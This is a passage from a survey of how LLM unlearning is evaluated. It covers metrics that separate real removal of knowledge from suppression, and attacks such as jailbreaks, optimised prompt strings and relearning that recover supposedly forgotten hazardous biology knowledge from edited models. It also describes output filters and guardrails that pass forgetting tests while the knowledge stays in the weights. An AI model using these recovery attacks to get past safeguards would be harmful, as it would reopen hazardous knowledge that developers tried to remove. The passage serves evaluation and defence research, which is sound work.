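Cooper and colleagues class weight edits as suppression based on what the methods guarantee. To determine whether a given edited model still has the knowledge, researchers have to examine that model.

Sometimes reading a model's answers after unlearning is enough to show that it still knows what it was meant to forget. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used NPO to try to make Llama-3.2-1B forget 10% of TOFU's authors. They then asked it which language one of those authors, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, usually writes in. Before unlearning, the model said that she typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. Afterwards it said, "She mainly writes in English."

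The new answer still gave the fact, but ROUGE-L fell from 1.00 to 0.20 because the answer was short and shared only "writes in English" with the original. The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06. Both scores would normally count as successful forgetting, but the model had not even suppressed the fact, since no attack was needed to recover it.

Li, Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to what they call the squeezing effect. A model's probabilities for all possible answers must add up to 1, so when training makes one answer less likely, others must become more likely. If the rest keep their relative sizes, each alternative answer j changes from p(j) to

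p′(j) = p(j) · (1 − p′(target)) / (1 − p(target))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original sentence has a probability of 0.90, a paraphrase of it 0.06, and a sentence naming the wrong language 0.01. Training lowers the original to 0.05. The other answers now share 0.95 instead of 0.10, so each becomes 9.5 times as likely. The paraphrase rises to 0.57 and the wrong answer only to about 0.10, so the model will usually give the right answer in different words.

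The proposed remedy penalises the model's own most confident answers as well as the original sentence. This should catch more paraphrases, but it is still what Yoon and colleagues call likelihood suppression. The example is a single answer from a very small model, chosen to illustrate the problem, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is.

Refusal can also hide knowledge that a model still has. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), researchers trained image-and-text models to refuse and to lose the knowledge as separate goals. When they left out the knowledge goal, the model still refused reliably, but its forgetting scores got worse, including on a multiple-choice test.

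Diamant and colleagues provide broader evidence by testing five weight edits on WMDP. They then remeasured accuracy under several kinds of attack and recorded the highest result. For each field, they also wrote 100 harmless questions that resemble the hazardous ones. The figures below are percentages for biology on Llama-3-8B. SimNPO is a version of NPO without the reference copy of the model. OrthoGrad adjusts each training step to avoid interfering with retained data, and ELM trains the model to stop sounding like an expert on the subject.

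| Method | Forget questions | Forget questions, most successful attack | MMLU | Harmless neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.1 | not tested | 60.1 | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 38 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 36 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 48 |

RMU and SimNPO score almost the same on the standard test, at 25.0% and 26.1%. Under attack, SimNPO regains about 80% of the original model's accuracy above chance, and RMU regains about 7%. Guessing among four options can't explain SimNPO's 60% score under attack, so SimNPO had suppressed most of the knowledge without removing it. The same is true of NPO and ELM to a lesser degree, while OrthoGrad regains even more than SimNPO.

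RMU's result is harder to interpret, since the edited model may resist attacks partly because it can no longer handle biology questions at all. It scores 26% on the harmless questions, close to chance, and lost 20 points on MMLU. Damage can't be the whole explanation, because SimNPO caused about as much on both measures and attacks still recovered the knowledge.

RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by only about one point, and the model's accuracy on the forget questions rose only from 31.7% to 36.4% under attack. But its accuracy on the harmless questions fell from 98% to 47%. The harmless questions may be less advanced than intended, since the original Llama-3-8B answered all 100 correctly. GPT-5.2 wrote them, and only language models, including GPT-5.2, checked the biology ones. The exact size of the losses is therefore uncertain, but drops of 50 to 70 points are too large to dismiss.

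The attacks also test the argument that only outputs matter. The most successful ones generally required access to the weights. On Llama-3-8B, two jailbreaks that didn't need this access left every edited model below 26% accuracy in biology. Another test without access to the weights raised ELM from 33.2% to 39.1% but recovered nothing from the other four edited models. Suppression therefore held up fairly well on Llama-3-8B against users who can reach the model only through an interface. It did not hold up on Zephyr-7B with ELM, where an attack that used only conversation raised accuracy from 26.6% to 54.1%.

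Internal measurements can also distinguish models whose outputs look alike. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's activations for a question that names a subject with those for the same question with the name removed. The differences tend to point in the same direction across questions when the model knows the subject, and to scatter when it doesn't. This method separated Harry Potter from TOFU's invented authors in all ten models tested.

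After unlearning, the measurements differed between RMU and methods that mainly change outputs, such as gradient ascent, even when their ROUGE-L scores were indistinguishable. They were worse at predicting how much an attack would recover. For one of four kinds of attack, models with more scatter tended to show less recovery, with a rank correlation of about −0.5 across some 45 edited models, but the direction of the relationship depended on the attack. Peleg and colleagues concede that there is "no true oracle" for what a model knows, because the ideal comparison would be a model trained from scratch without the subject.

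Attacks can give much stronger evidence that knowledge was suppressed than that it was removed. If an attack recovers an answer that it didn't supply, the model must have kept the knowledge. But if every attack fails, the knowledge may be gone, the model may be too damaged to use it, or a better attack may still succeed.

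## Proposed metrics that would tell removal from suppression

Thaker and colleagues ended their March 2024 guardrail paper by asking for metrics that could separate prompting from fine-tuning, since most benchmarks scored only outputs. They suggested measuring properties of the weights directly, because a guardrail can't change those, but they didn't propose such a metric. They also left out membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a given text, because it would have taken too much compute on large forget sets.

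### What the same group recommended

The *Position* paper, from largely the same group, followed in October with a list of recommendations, two of which come from experience with filters. Thaker and colleagues recommend using several question formats, some of them hidden from developers, partly because anyone who designs a filter has to look at the questions it will receive and can easily fit it to a public test set. They also recommend questions that mix forbidden and permitted material. Both tests need only query access and would catch a guardrail that relies on the wording of the test, as the first version of ECO did. A guardrail that recognised the subject in any format would still pass, even though all the knowledge remained in the weights.

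The advice to separate unlearning from "censorship" responds to benchmarks such as RWKU, which name a subject but no documents to delete. The advice to use membership tests comes from older privacy research. Thaker and colleagues now considered such tests practical, either on fine-tuning data, where retraining takes little compute, or with newer statistical techniques. An output filter fails a membership test, as its PrivLeak score on MUSE showed, but only if the tester can read the token probabilities of the model behind the filter.

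They also want authors to state what an attacker can do. The guardrail work probably contributed to this, since a filter is adequate only if nobody can get around it. A paper should specify:

- whether users ask ordinary questions or craft inputs to break the system
- whether anyone can download the weights or train the model further
- whether the interface returns token probabilities or only text, and how many queries it allows
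- whether an attacker can still use the model from before the deletion

Because the empirical tests were so brittle, Thaker and colleagues recommended more work on exact methods, which guarantee removal by construction, as no filter can. One of these, SISA, divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If there are ten equal parts and a deletion request affects one of them, the developer retrains one model on a tenth of the data. But exact methods mostly work for smaller models or for fine-tuning, so large models still need empirical tests.

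### FADE: comparing whole distributions of answers

TOFU's forget quality already compares an unlearned model with a retrained one, but only on answers that GPT-4 wrote in advance. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) show that the score depends heavily on which answers are used. They used gradient ascent to make Llama-3.1-8B forget 1% of TOFU's fictitious authors. Forget quality improved from −20.7 to −5.0 on their logarithmic scale, where 0 is best. But the model could still recite the original answers word for word, and the score was −31 when they computed it with those answers instead of GPT-4's paraphrases.

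Their alternative, FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence), uses answers that the two models write themselves. Let p_R(x | q) be the probability that the retrained model gives answer x to question q, and p_U(x | q) the same for the unlearned model. Then

FADE = E over x from p_R of [ log( p_R(x | q) / p_U(x | q) ) ] + E over x from p_U of [ log( p_U(x | q) / p_R(x | q) ) ]

E is an average over sampled answers, with 100 per question from each model. The first term is large if the unlearned model rarely gives the guesses a retrained model would make. The second is large if the unlearned model writes things a retrained model wouldn't, such as refusals or gibberish. The sum is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

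In an example with invented numbers, an author's father can only be a dermatologist or a photographer. The retrained model gives these answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the unlearned model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The first term is 0.6·log(0.6/0.3) + 0.4·log(0.4/0.7), or about 0.19. The second is about 0.18, so FADE is about 0.38.

Since two retrained models also differ slightly, Cho and colleagues retrained with three random seeds and used the distance between the resulting models as the baseline. None of the five weight edits they tested on TOFU came close to that baseline. With preference optimisation and NPO, the distance from the retrained model levelled off far above the baseline. With gradient ascent, it kept growing as training went on, whether or not the method also trained on retained data.

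The sampled answers show why. When asked about the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, one retrained model answered "a professional videographer" about 30% of the time. The model trained with preference optimisation gave that answer a probability below one in a million. Its most likely reply was a refusal, which the retrained model would practically never write. Its next two most likely replies correctly said he was a civil engineer, so the model had not even suppressed the fact reliably. A fifth method, inverted hinge loss, had nearly ideal forget quality and model utility on the 10% set, but it answered this question by repeating the word "the".

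Cho and colleagues found the same pattern in image generators, using an approximation of the formula. The distance for Monet's style was 84 before unlearning and between 172 and 335 after it, depending on which of four methods was used. Two retrained models were 0.27 apart. Yet two of the methods had scored 99% and 100% on the usual test, in which a classifier checks that the pictures no longer look like Monet's.

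Cho and colleagues didn't test guardrails, but some results follow from the formula. TOFU's name search would block most of the retrained model's guesses, because they repeat the author's name. The filtered system would give those guesses zero probability, so the formula's first term would be infinite. A prompt that makes the model refuse would also get a bad score, though a finite one.

FADE measures behaviour, so a low score doesn't prove removal. Suppose a guardrail recognises questions about authors the main model was meant to forget and sends them to a second, smaller model that never trained on those authors. If the second model guesses much as a retrained model would, FADE could be low even though the main model still holds everything. A tester who suspects this has to run the main model on its own.

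### The cost of a retrained model

FADE needs a retrained model, and its baseline needs several. Retraining is feasible on TOFU, but usually not for data from a large model's original training. On WMDP, a retrained model can't even be defined.

The need for a retrained model also affects how researchers tune their methods. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna and colleagues ran 27 tuning trials for each of eight weight-editing methods. They chose among the trials by memorisation and utility and measured privacy only afterwards, because the privacy scores require a retrained model, which a developer would not have in practice. NPO, one of the eight, scored 0.06 on privacy, where the retrained model scores 1.

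Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes for a full retraining. If the forget data came in during fine-tuning, a developer can repeat only that stage without it. Otherwise, the developer could retrain a smaller model to estimate the effect of leaving the data out, or use the last copy of the model saved before the data was added. Each substitute has weaknesses. The saved copy, for example, also lacks everything the model later learned from permitted data.

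### Testing for skills that the data taught

With a reference model, testers can also check for effects beyond the forgotten answers. Yoon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include new tasks that rely on a skill the forget data may have taught, without reusing any of its questions. If a company must make its model unlearn mathematical solutions taken from a competitor's model, the tester would use different mathematical problems. If the forget set contains poisoned examples, the tester would measure how often the trigger still works.

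Suppose a model trained with the disputed solutions solves 60% of a set of new problems, and a model retrained without them solves 40%. An unlearned model should also solve about 40%. If it solves 60%, the solutions probably still influence it. A score of 10% would also be a failure, because the edit would have removed skills that came from permitted data.

The target on these tasks is the retrained model's score, unlike on a benchmark's usual retain questions, where a higher score is always better. The test works only if training on the forget data measurably changed performance on the tasks. If the model solves 60% of them whether or not it was trained on the solutions, the result can't show whether the solutions' influence was removed.

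A filter that blocked only questions from the disputed dataset would fail, since the unchanged model would still solve 60% of the new problems, while one that blocked all mathematics would lower the score too far. To pass, a guardrail would have to make the model worse at mathematics by the right amount, for instance by spoiling a third of its correct answers, which is possible but would be a strange design. The test needs only ordinary queries and the retrained model's score, so an outside auditor could run it without access to any weights. It seems the most promising of the proposed tests for models available only through an interface, although it suits data that taught a general skill much better than data about one private person.

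### OpenUnlearning's audit of the metrics

Dorna and colleagues tested twelve existing metrics rather than proposing a new one. They measured each metric's faithfulness as the AUC described earlier, using 30 versions of Llama-3.2-1B that had learned about the authors in TOFU's forget set and 30 that hadn't.

Suppose three models with the knowledge have ROUGE scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and three without it have 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Pairing each model in the first group with each in the second gives nine pairs. The model with the knowledge scores higher in all but one (0.5 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

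Robustness covers two further tests. The first is quantization to four bits, after which a weight can take only 16 values. If an edit moved a weight only slightly, the old and new values may round to the same number, which undoes that part of the edit. Quantization adds no information, so a forgetting score shouldn't get worse. The formula is

Q = min( score before / score after, 1 )

where a higher score means more remaining knowledge. If ROUGE on the forget questions rises from 0.3 to 0.6 after quantization, Q is 0.5.

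The second is a relearning test. Dorna and colleagues trained both the unlearned and the retrained model briefly on the forget set and compared how much their scores rose:

R = min( rise in the retrained model's score / rise in the unlearned model's score, 1 )

If the retrained model's score rises by 0.15 and the unlearned model's by 0.30, R is 0.5. The unlearned model gained twice as much from the same material, which suggests that it still had some of the knowledge.

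They used roughly 400 models made with eight weight edits. They excluded any that had lost more than 20% of their utility and any that didn't count as unlearned on the metric in question. The table shows six of the twelve metrics.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
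| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership test (Min-K%) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

ROUGE scored 0.93 for stability under quantization but 0.48 for relearning, because many models it rated as unlearned regained the answers much faster than the retrained model learned them. Extraction strength did best overall. It measures how much of the true answer a tester has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If the first two words of a ten-word answer are enough, the model has clearly memorised it.

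Membership tests, which the *Position* paper recommended, are among the most faithful metrics, in that they separate models that trained on the authors from models that didn't. They do poorly under quantization, though, so a model that passes may fail after this routine deployment step.

None of the models in the audit had a guardrail. The 60 models in the faithfulness test differed only in their training, and the rest came from weight edits. Adding guardrails would test whether a metric still detects knowledge when something outside the weights hides it. In the small example above, an output filter could lower the ROUGE score of the model at 0.9 to zero. That model would then lose all three of its pairs, and the AUC would fall from 0.89 to 5/9, or 0.56. In the real audit, adding a filtered copy of each of the 30 models with the knowledge would lower ROUGE's faithfulness from 0.79 to about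 0.40, if every copy scored below every model without the knowledge. A metric based on the model's internal activations would keep its original score.

The robustness tests can overstate a guardrail's robustness. If the tester quantizes or retrains the model but leaves a perfect output filter in place, the forget score stays at zero and the system looks completely robust. If the tester removes the filter first, the model answers everything without any relearning. Both tests therefore require access to the weights and a statement of which parts of the system the tester left running.

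Dorna and colleagues also used the better metrics to rank the eight edits. The retrained model scored 0.31 for forgetting, where 1 means no trace of the answers. SimNPO came first, with a nearly identical forgetting score of 0.32. Gradient ascent combined with training on retained data scored 0.97 but came last overall, because it had moved so far from the retrained model that it failed the privacy tests. An output filter would presumably fail them for the same reason if the tester scored its refusals. Dorna and colleagues warn that a different ranking procedure can produce a very different order.

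### Moving activations from one model to another

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) proposes the Unlearning Depth Score, which tests whether the original model can still recover the forgotten answer from the unlearned model's activations. The score does not use the text that the unlearned model generates.

It uses three models: the original, the retrained and the unlearned one. For each question, the tester proceeds as follows.

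1. Give the original model the question and the true answer, and record the log-probability it assigns to the key words of the answer, such as "historical fiction".
2. Run the retrained model on the same text and copy its activations at one layer, at the positions from which the model predicts those words.
3. Put these activations into the original model in place of its own, let the remaining layers run, and record how far the log-probability falls. Call this fall Δ₁. It shows how much the original model had at that layer that the retrained model lacks.
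4. Repeat with activations from the unlearned model, and call the fall Δ₂.
5. Do this for every layer, and keep only layers where Δ₁ is above 0.05.

If the unlearned model has lost the knowledge, its activations should be as unhelpful as the retrained model's, so Δ₂ should be about equal to Δ₁. If it still has the knowledge, the original model can read the answer from them, and Δ₂ is close to zero. The score for one question is

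UDS = Σ Δ₁ · clip(Δ₂ / Δ₁, 0, 1) / Σ Δ₁

summed over the layers kept. "Clip" limits the ratio to the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that the answer is as hard to recover as from the retrained model.

In one example, a model had learned by preference optimisation to say "I don't know", and the forgotten answer was "historical fiction". At layer 13, the retrained model's activations lowered that answer's log-probability by 1.299, but the unlearned model's lowered it by only 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. Over all layers the score was 0.209, so most of the knowledge was still there. The logit lens, a simpler method that translates each layer's activations directly into words, gave the same model 0.801, which would suggest that most of the knowledge had gone. Lee, Kim and Jo think unlearning rearranged the activations so that the logit lens could no longer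 decode them but the original model's later layers still could.

They then repeated OpenUnlearning's audit with their score and 19 other metrics, using a similar set of 60 models for faithfulness and 150 unlearned models for robustness. They changed the robustness formulas to penalise changes in both directions, because the old ones penalised only a return of knowledge. For example, if quantization garbles a model's writing, its ROUGE score falls, and the old formula counts that as perfect stability.

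| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |
| Similarity of activations (CKA) | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 |

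The depth score ranked first of the 20, both overall and for faithfulness. Its faithfulness lead over the truth ratio is only 0.024, which could easily change with another set of models, since ROUGE's faithfulness differs by about 0.07 between the two audits. Its lead in robustness is much larger but depends partly on formulas that Lee, Kim and Jo rewrote. The last row shows that looking inside a model isn't enough by itself, because CKA measures the general similarity between two models' activations, which can change a great deal while the knowledge stays.

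Of the metrics here, the depth score gives the clearest result for a guardrail. Lee, Kim and Jo scored the original models, without any unlearning, at three sizes and got between 0.000 and 0.008. An output filter doesn't change the activations, so a filtered model would get the same score as the original, however well it did on ROUGE. A prompt comes before the question and could change the activations somewhat. A guardrail such as GUARD-IT, which deliberately changes activations, might raise the score a good deal, but the score would return to about 0 if the tester switched the guardrail off.

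Intermediate scores on the scale are also useful. TOFU's three forget sets are nested, so a model retrained without the 5% set has still seen half of the 10% set. It scored 0.496 at the smallest size, close to the expected 0.5. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest 0.77 as the threshold for calling a model erased.

Scores for individual questions can reveal uneven forgetting that an average over the whole forget set would hide. One model, trained to answer "I don't know", scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on everything else, including names and book titles.

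The main drawback is that the tester needs the weights of both the unlearned model and the original, and normally a retrained model too. Without a retrained model, the tester can still compute Δ₂ and use it to compare methods. On the 150 models, this produced almost the same ranking as the full score, with a rank correlation of 0.994, but it gave no fixed point that would mark successful removal. A company that has deleted the original model, perhaps to comply with the same request, could not run the test at all.

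Another weakness is that the score is clipped at 1, so a model so damaged that its activations are useless would score the same as one that had forgotten cleanly. The score therefore needs to be paired with a utility test. Lee, Kim and Jo have validated the score only on TOFU, where the answers are short facts, and it is unclear how to apply it to a skill or a long explanation.

### Measuring how activations scatter

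Peleg and colleagues try to avoid needing any second model. Their measure, introduced in the previous section, starts from a difference in activations for each question i:

Δv_i = h(question i with the name) − h(question i without the name)

where h is the list of activations at one layer, averaged over the words of the question. The tester divides the questions into ten groups, averages the differences within each group, scales each average to length 1, and computes the mean squared distance between pairs of groups. In two dimensions, the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a squared distance of 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4. Directions at right angles have a squared distance of 2.

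The distances should be small for a subject the model knows. Peleg and colleagues tested this with 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about TOFU's invented authors. Averaged over ten models, the scatter was 1.2 larger for the invented authors, on a scale from 0 to 2. They picked the layer that best separated the two sets in each model, which makes the result look stronger, but a fixed layer at 80% of the model's depth also worked.

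Harry Potter and the invented authors differ in other ways besides whether the model was trained on them. Harry Potter is a single character whose name appears in every group of questions, while the invented authors are many people with rarer names. Peleg and colleagues acknowledge that replacing names may itself introduce artefacts. A cleaner comparison would use the same invented authors and measure the model before and after it is trained on them.

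The measure did detect some suppression. After gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B, ROUGE-L on the forget questions was zero, but the scatter was almost the same as the unmodified model's. An output filter wouldn't change the scatter at all, so a filtered model would correctly look like one that knows the subject.

Scatter is less useful for certifying removal. The negative correlation between scatter and recovery mentioned earlier came from an attack that puts worked examples in the prompt. For two other attacks, related measures of spread correlated positively with recovery, at 0.45 and 0.48, so a developer couldn't tell from high scatter alone whether the model was safer. Also, no threshold marks a subject as forgotten.

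The tester needs the model's activations but no retrained model, no earlier copy and no generated text. Peleg and colleagues suggest using it when an auditor works through an interface and may not generate text. Ordinary interfaces don't return activations, so the company would have to give the auditor access to them.

### When a test teaches what it claims to find

Evaluators who use attacks and relearning tests assume that a recovered answer was in the model all along. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests introduce the information into the model.

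They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each fictional author, and used Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions and tested it on others. The fictional authors are separate people, so learning about some shouldn't help with the rest, but accuracy on the other questions rose significantly. The questions evidently share patterns that a model can learn without knowing anything about the author. A relearning test that trained on permitted authors could therefore raise the score on forgotten ones even if no knowledge of them remained.

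This objection is serious for relearning tests without a control, but weaker against the OpenUnlearning version, which puts the retrained model through the same training. Shared patterns should help both models, and only the unlearned model's additional gain counts against it. WMDP has no retrained model, so the objection is harder to answer there.

Even then, the size of the recovery matters. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which RMU had lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on just five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. Five harmless examples could hardly have added that much knowledge of dangerous biology. They could have restored the model's use of the answer format, but the correct answers must have come mostly from knowledge already in the model.

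Feng and colleagues make a similar argument about prompts. One automated attack searches for a 100-token string that makes an unlearned model answer WMDP questions. With this string, the model scored nearly 55% on a biology test of about 1,300 questions. Picking one of four options takes 2 bits, so storing that many answers would take about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000 and carries up to 15 bits, so the string can hold about 1,500 bits, in principle enough for all those answers.

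That is an upper limit, and it seems a weak reason to think the string contained the answers. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to the answers to the other 1,290 or so. A follow-up experiment by Feng and colleagues is more worrying. They trained a small Llama model on the whole biology test until it had memorised it, then used that model and seven questions to search for a string. Putting the string in front of the questions raised the ordinary Llama model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. No unlearning had taken place, so the rise can't be a return of forgotten knowledge. The string may have carried information from the memorised test or helped the model use what it already knew. Either way, a rise of 14 points under this attack doesn't prove that unlearning failed.

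The result also depends on how the model has to answer. Under the same kind of attack, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the tester compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but only 26.3% when the model wrote out its answer.

Feng and colleagues derive two principles from this. "Minimal information injection" means a test should add as little information to the model as possible. They suggest that testers state a budget for this information, for example in bits. "Downstream task awareness" means a test should cover the ways people will use the model, so Feng and colleagues want results for several answer formats side by side.

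Re-teaching is hardly a concern for a guardrailed model, because removing an output filter gives the model no new information. Any knowledge it then shows was already there. This makes an unfiltered copy a good control for an attack. If the attack also raises that copy's score, as the string did for the ordinary Llama model, at least part of the rise is unrelated to unlearning.

Feng and colleagues also recommend stricter tests, which measure memorisation. The adversarial compression ratio divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly. If a 5-token prompt produces a 20-token sentence, the ratio is 4, and the prompt is too short to have contained the sentence. An earlier study applied this test to models that were only instructed to forget, and found that the instruction didn't remove the text. The ratio for Harry Potter material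 was also unchanged after Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning. Finding the shortest prompt normally requires access to the model's weights, and an output filter left in place would block the text the tester is looking for. A high ratio is strong evidence that the model kept the text, but Feng and colleagues stress that a low one is inconclusive, because a model can know a fact without having memorised any particular sentence about it.
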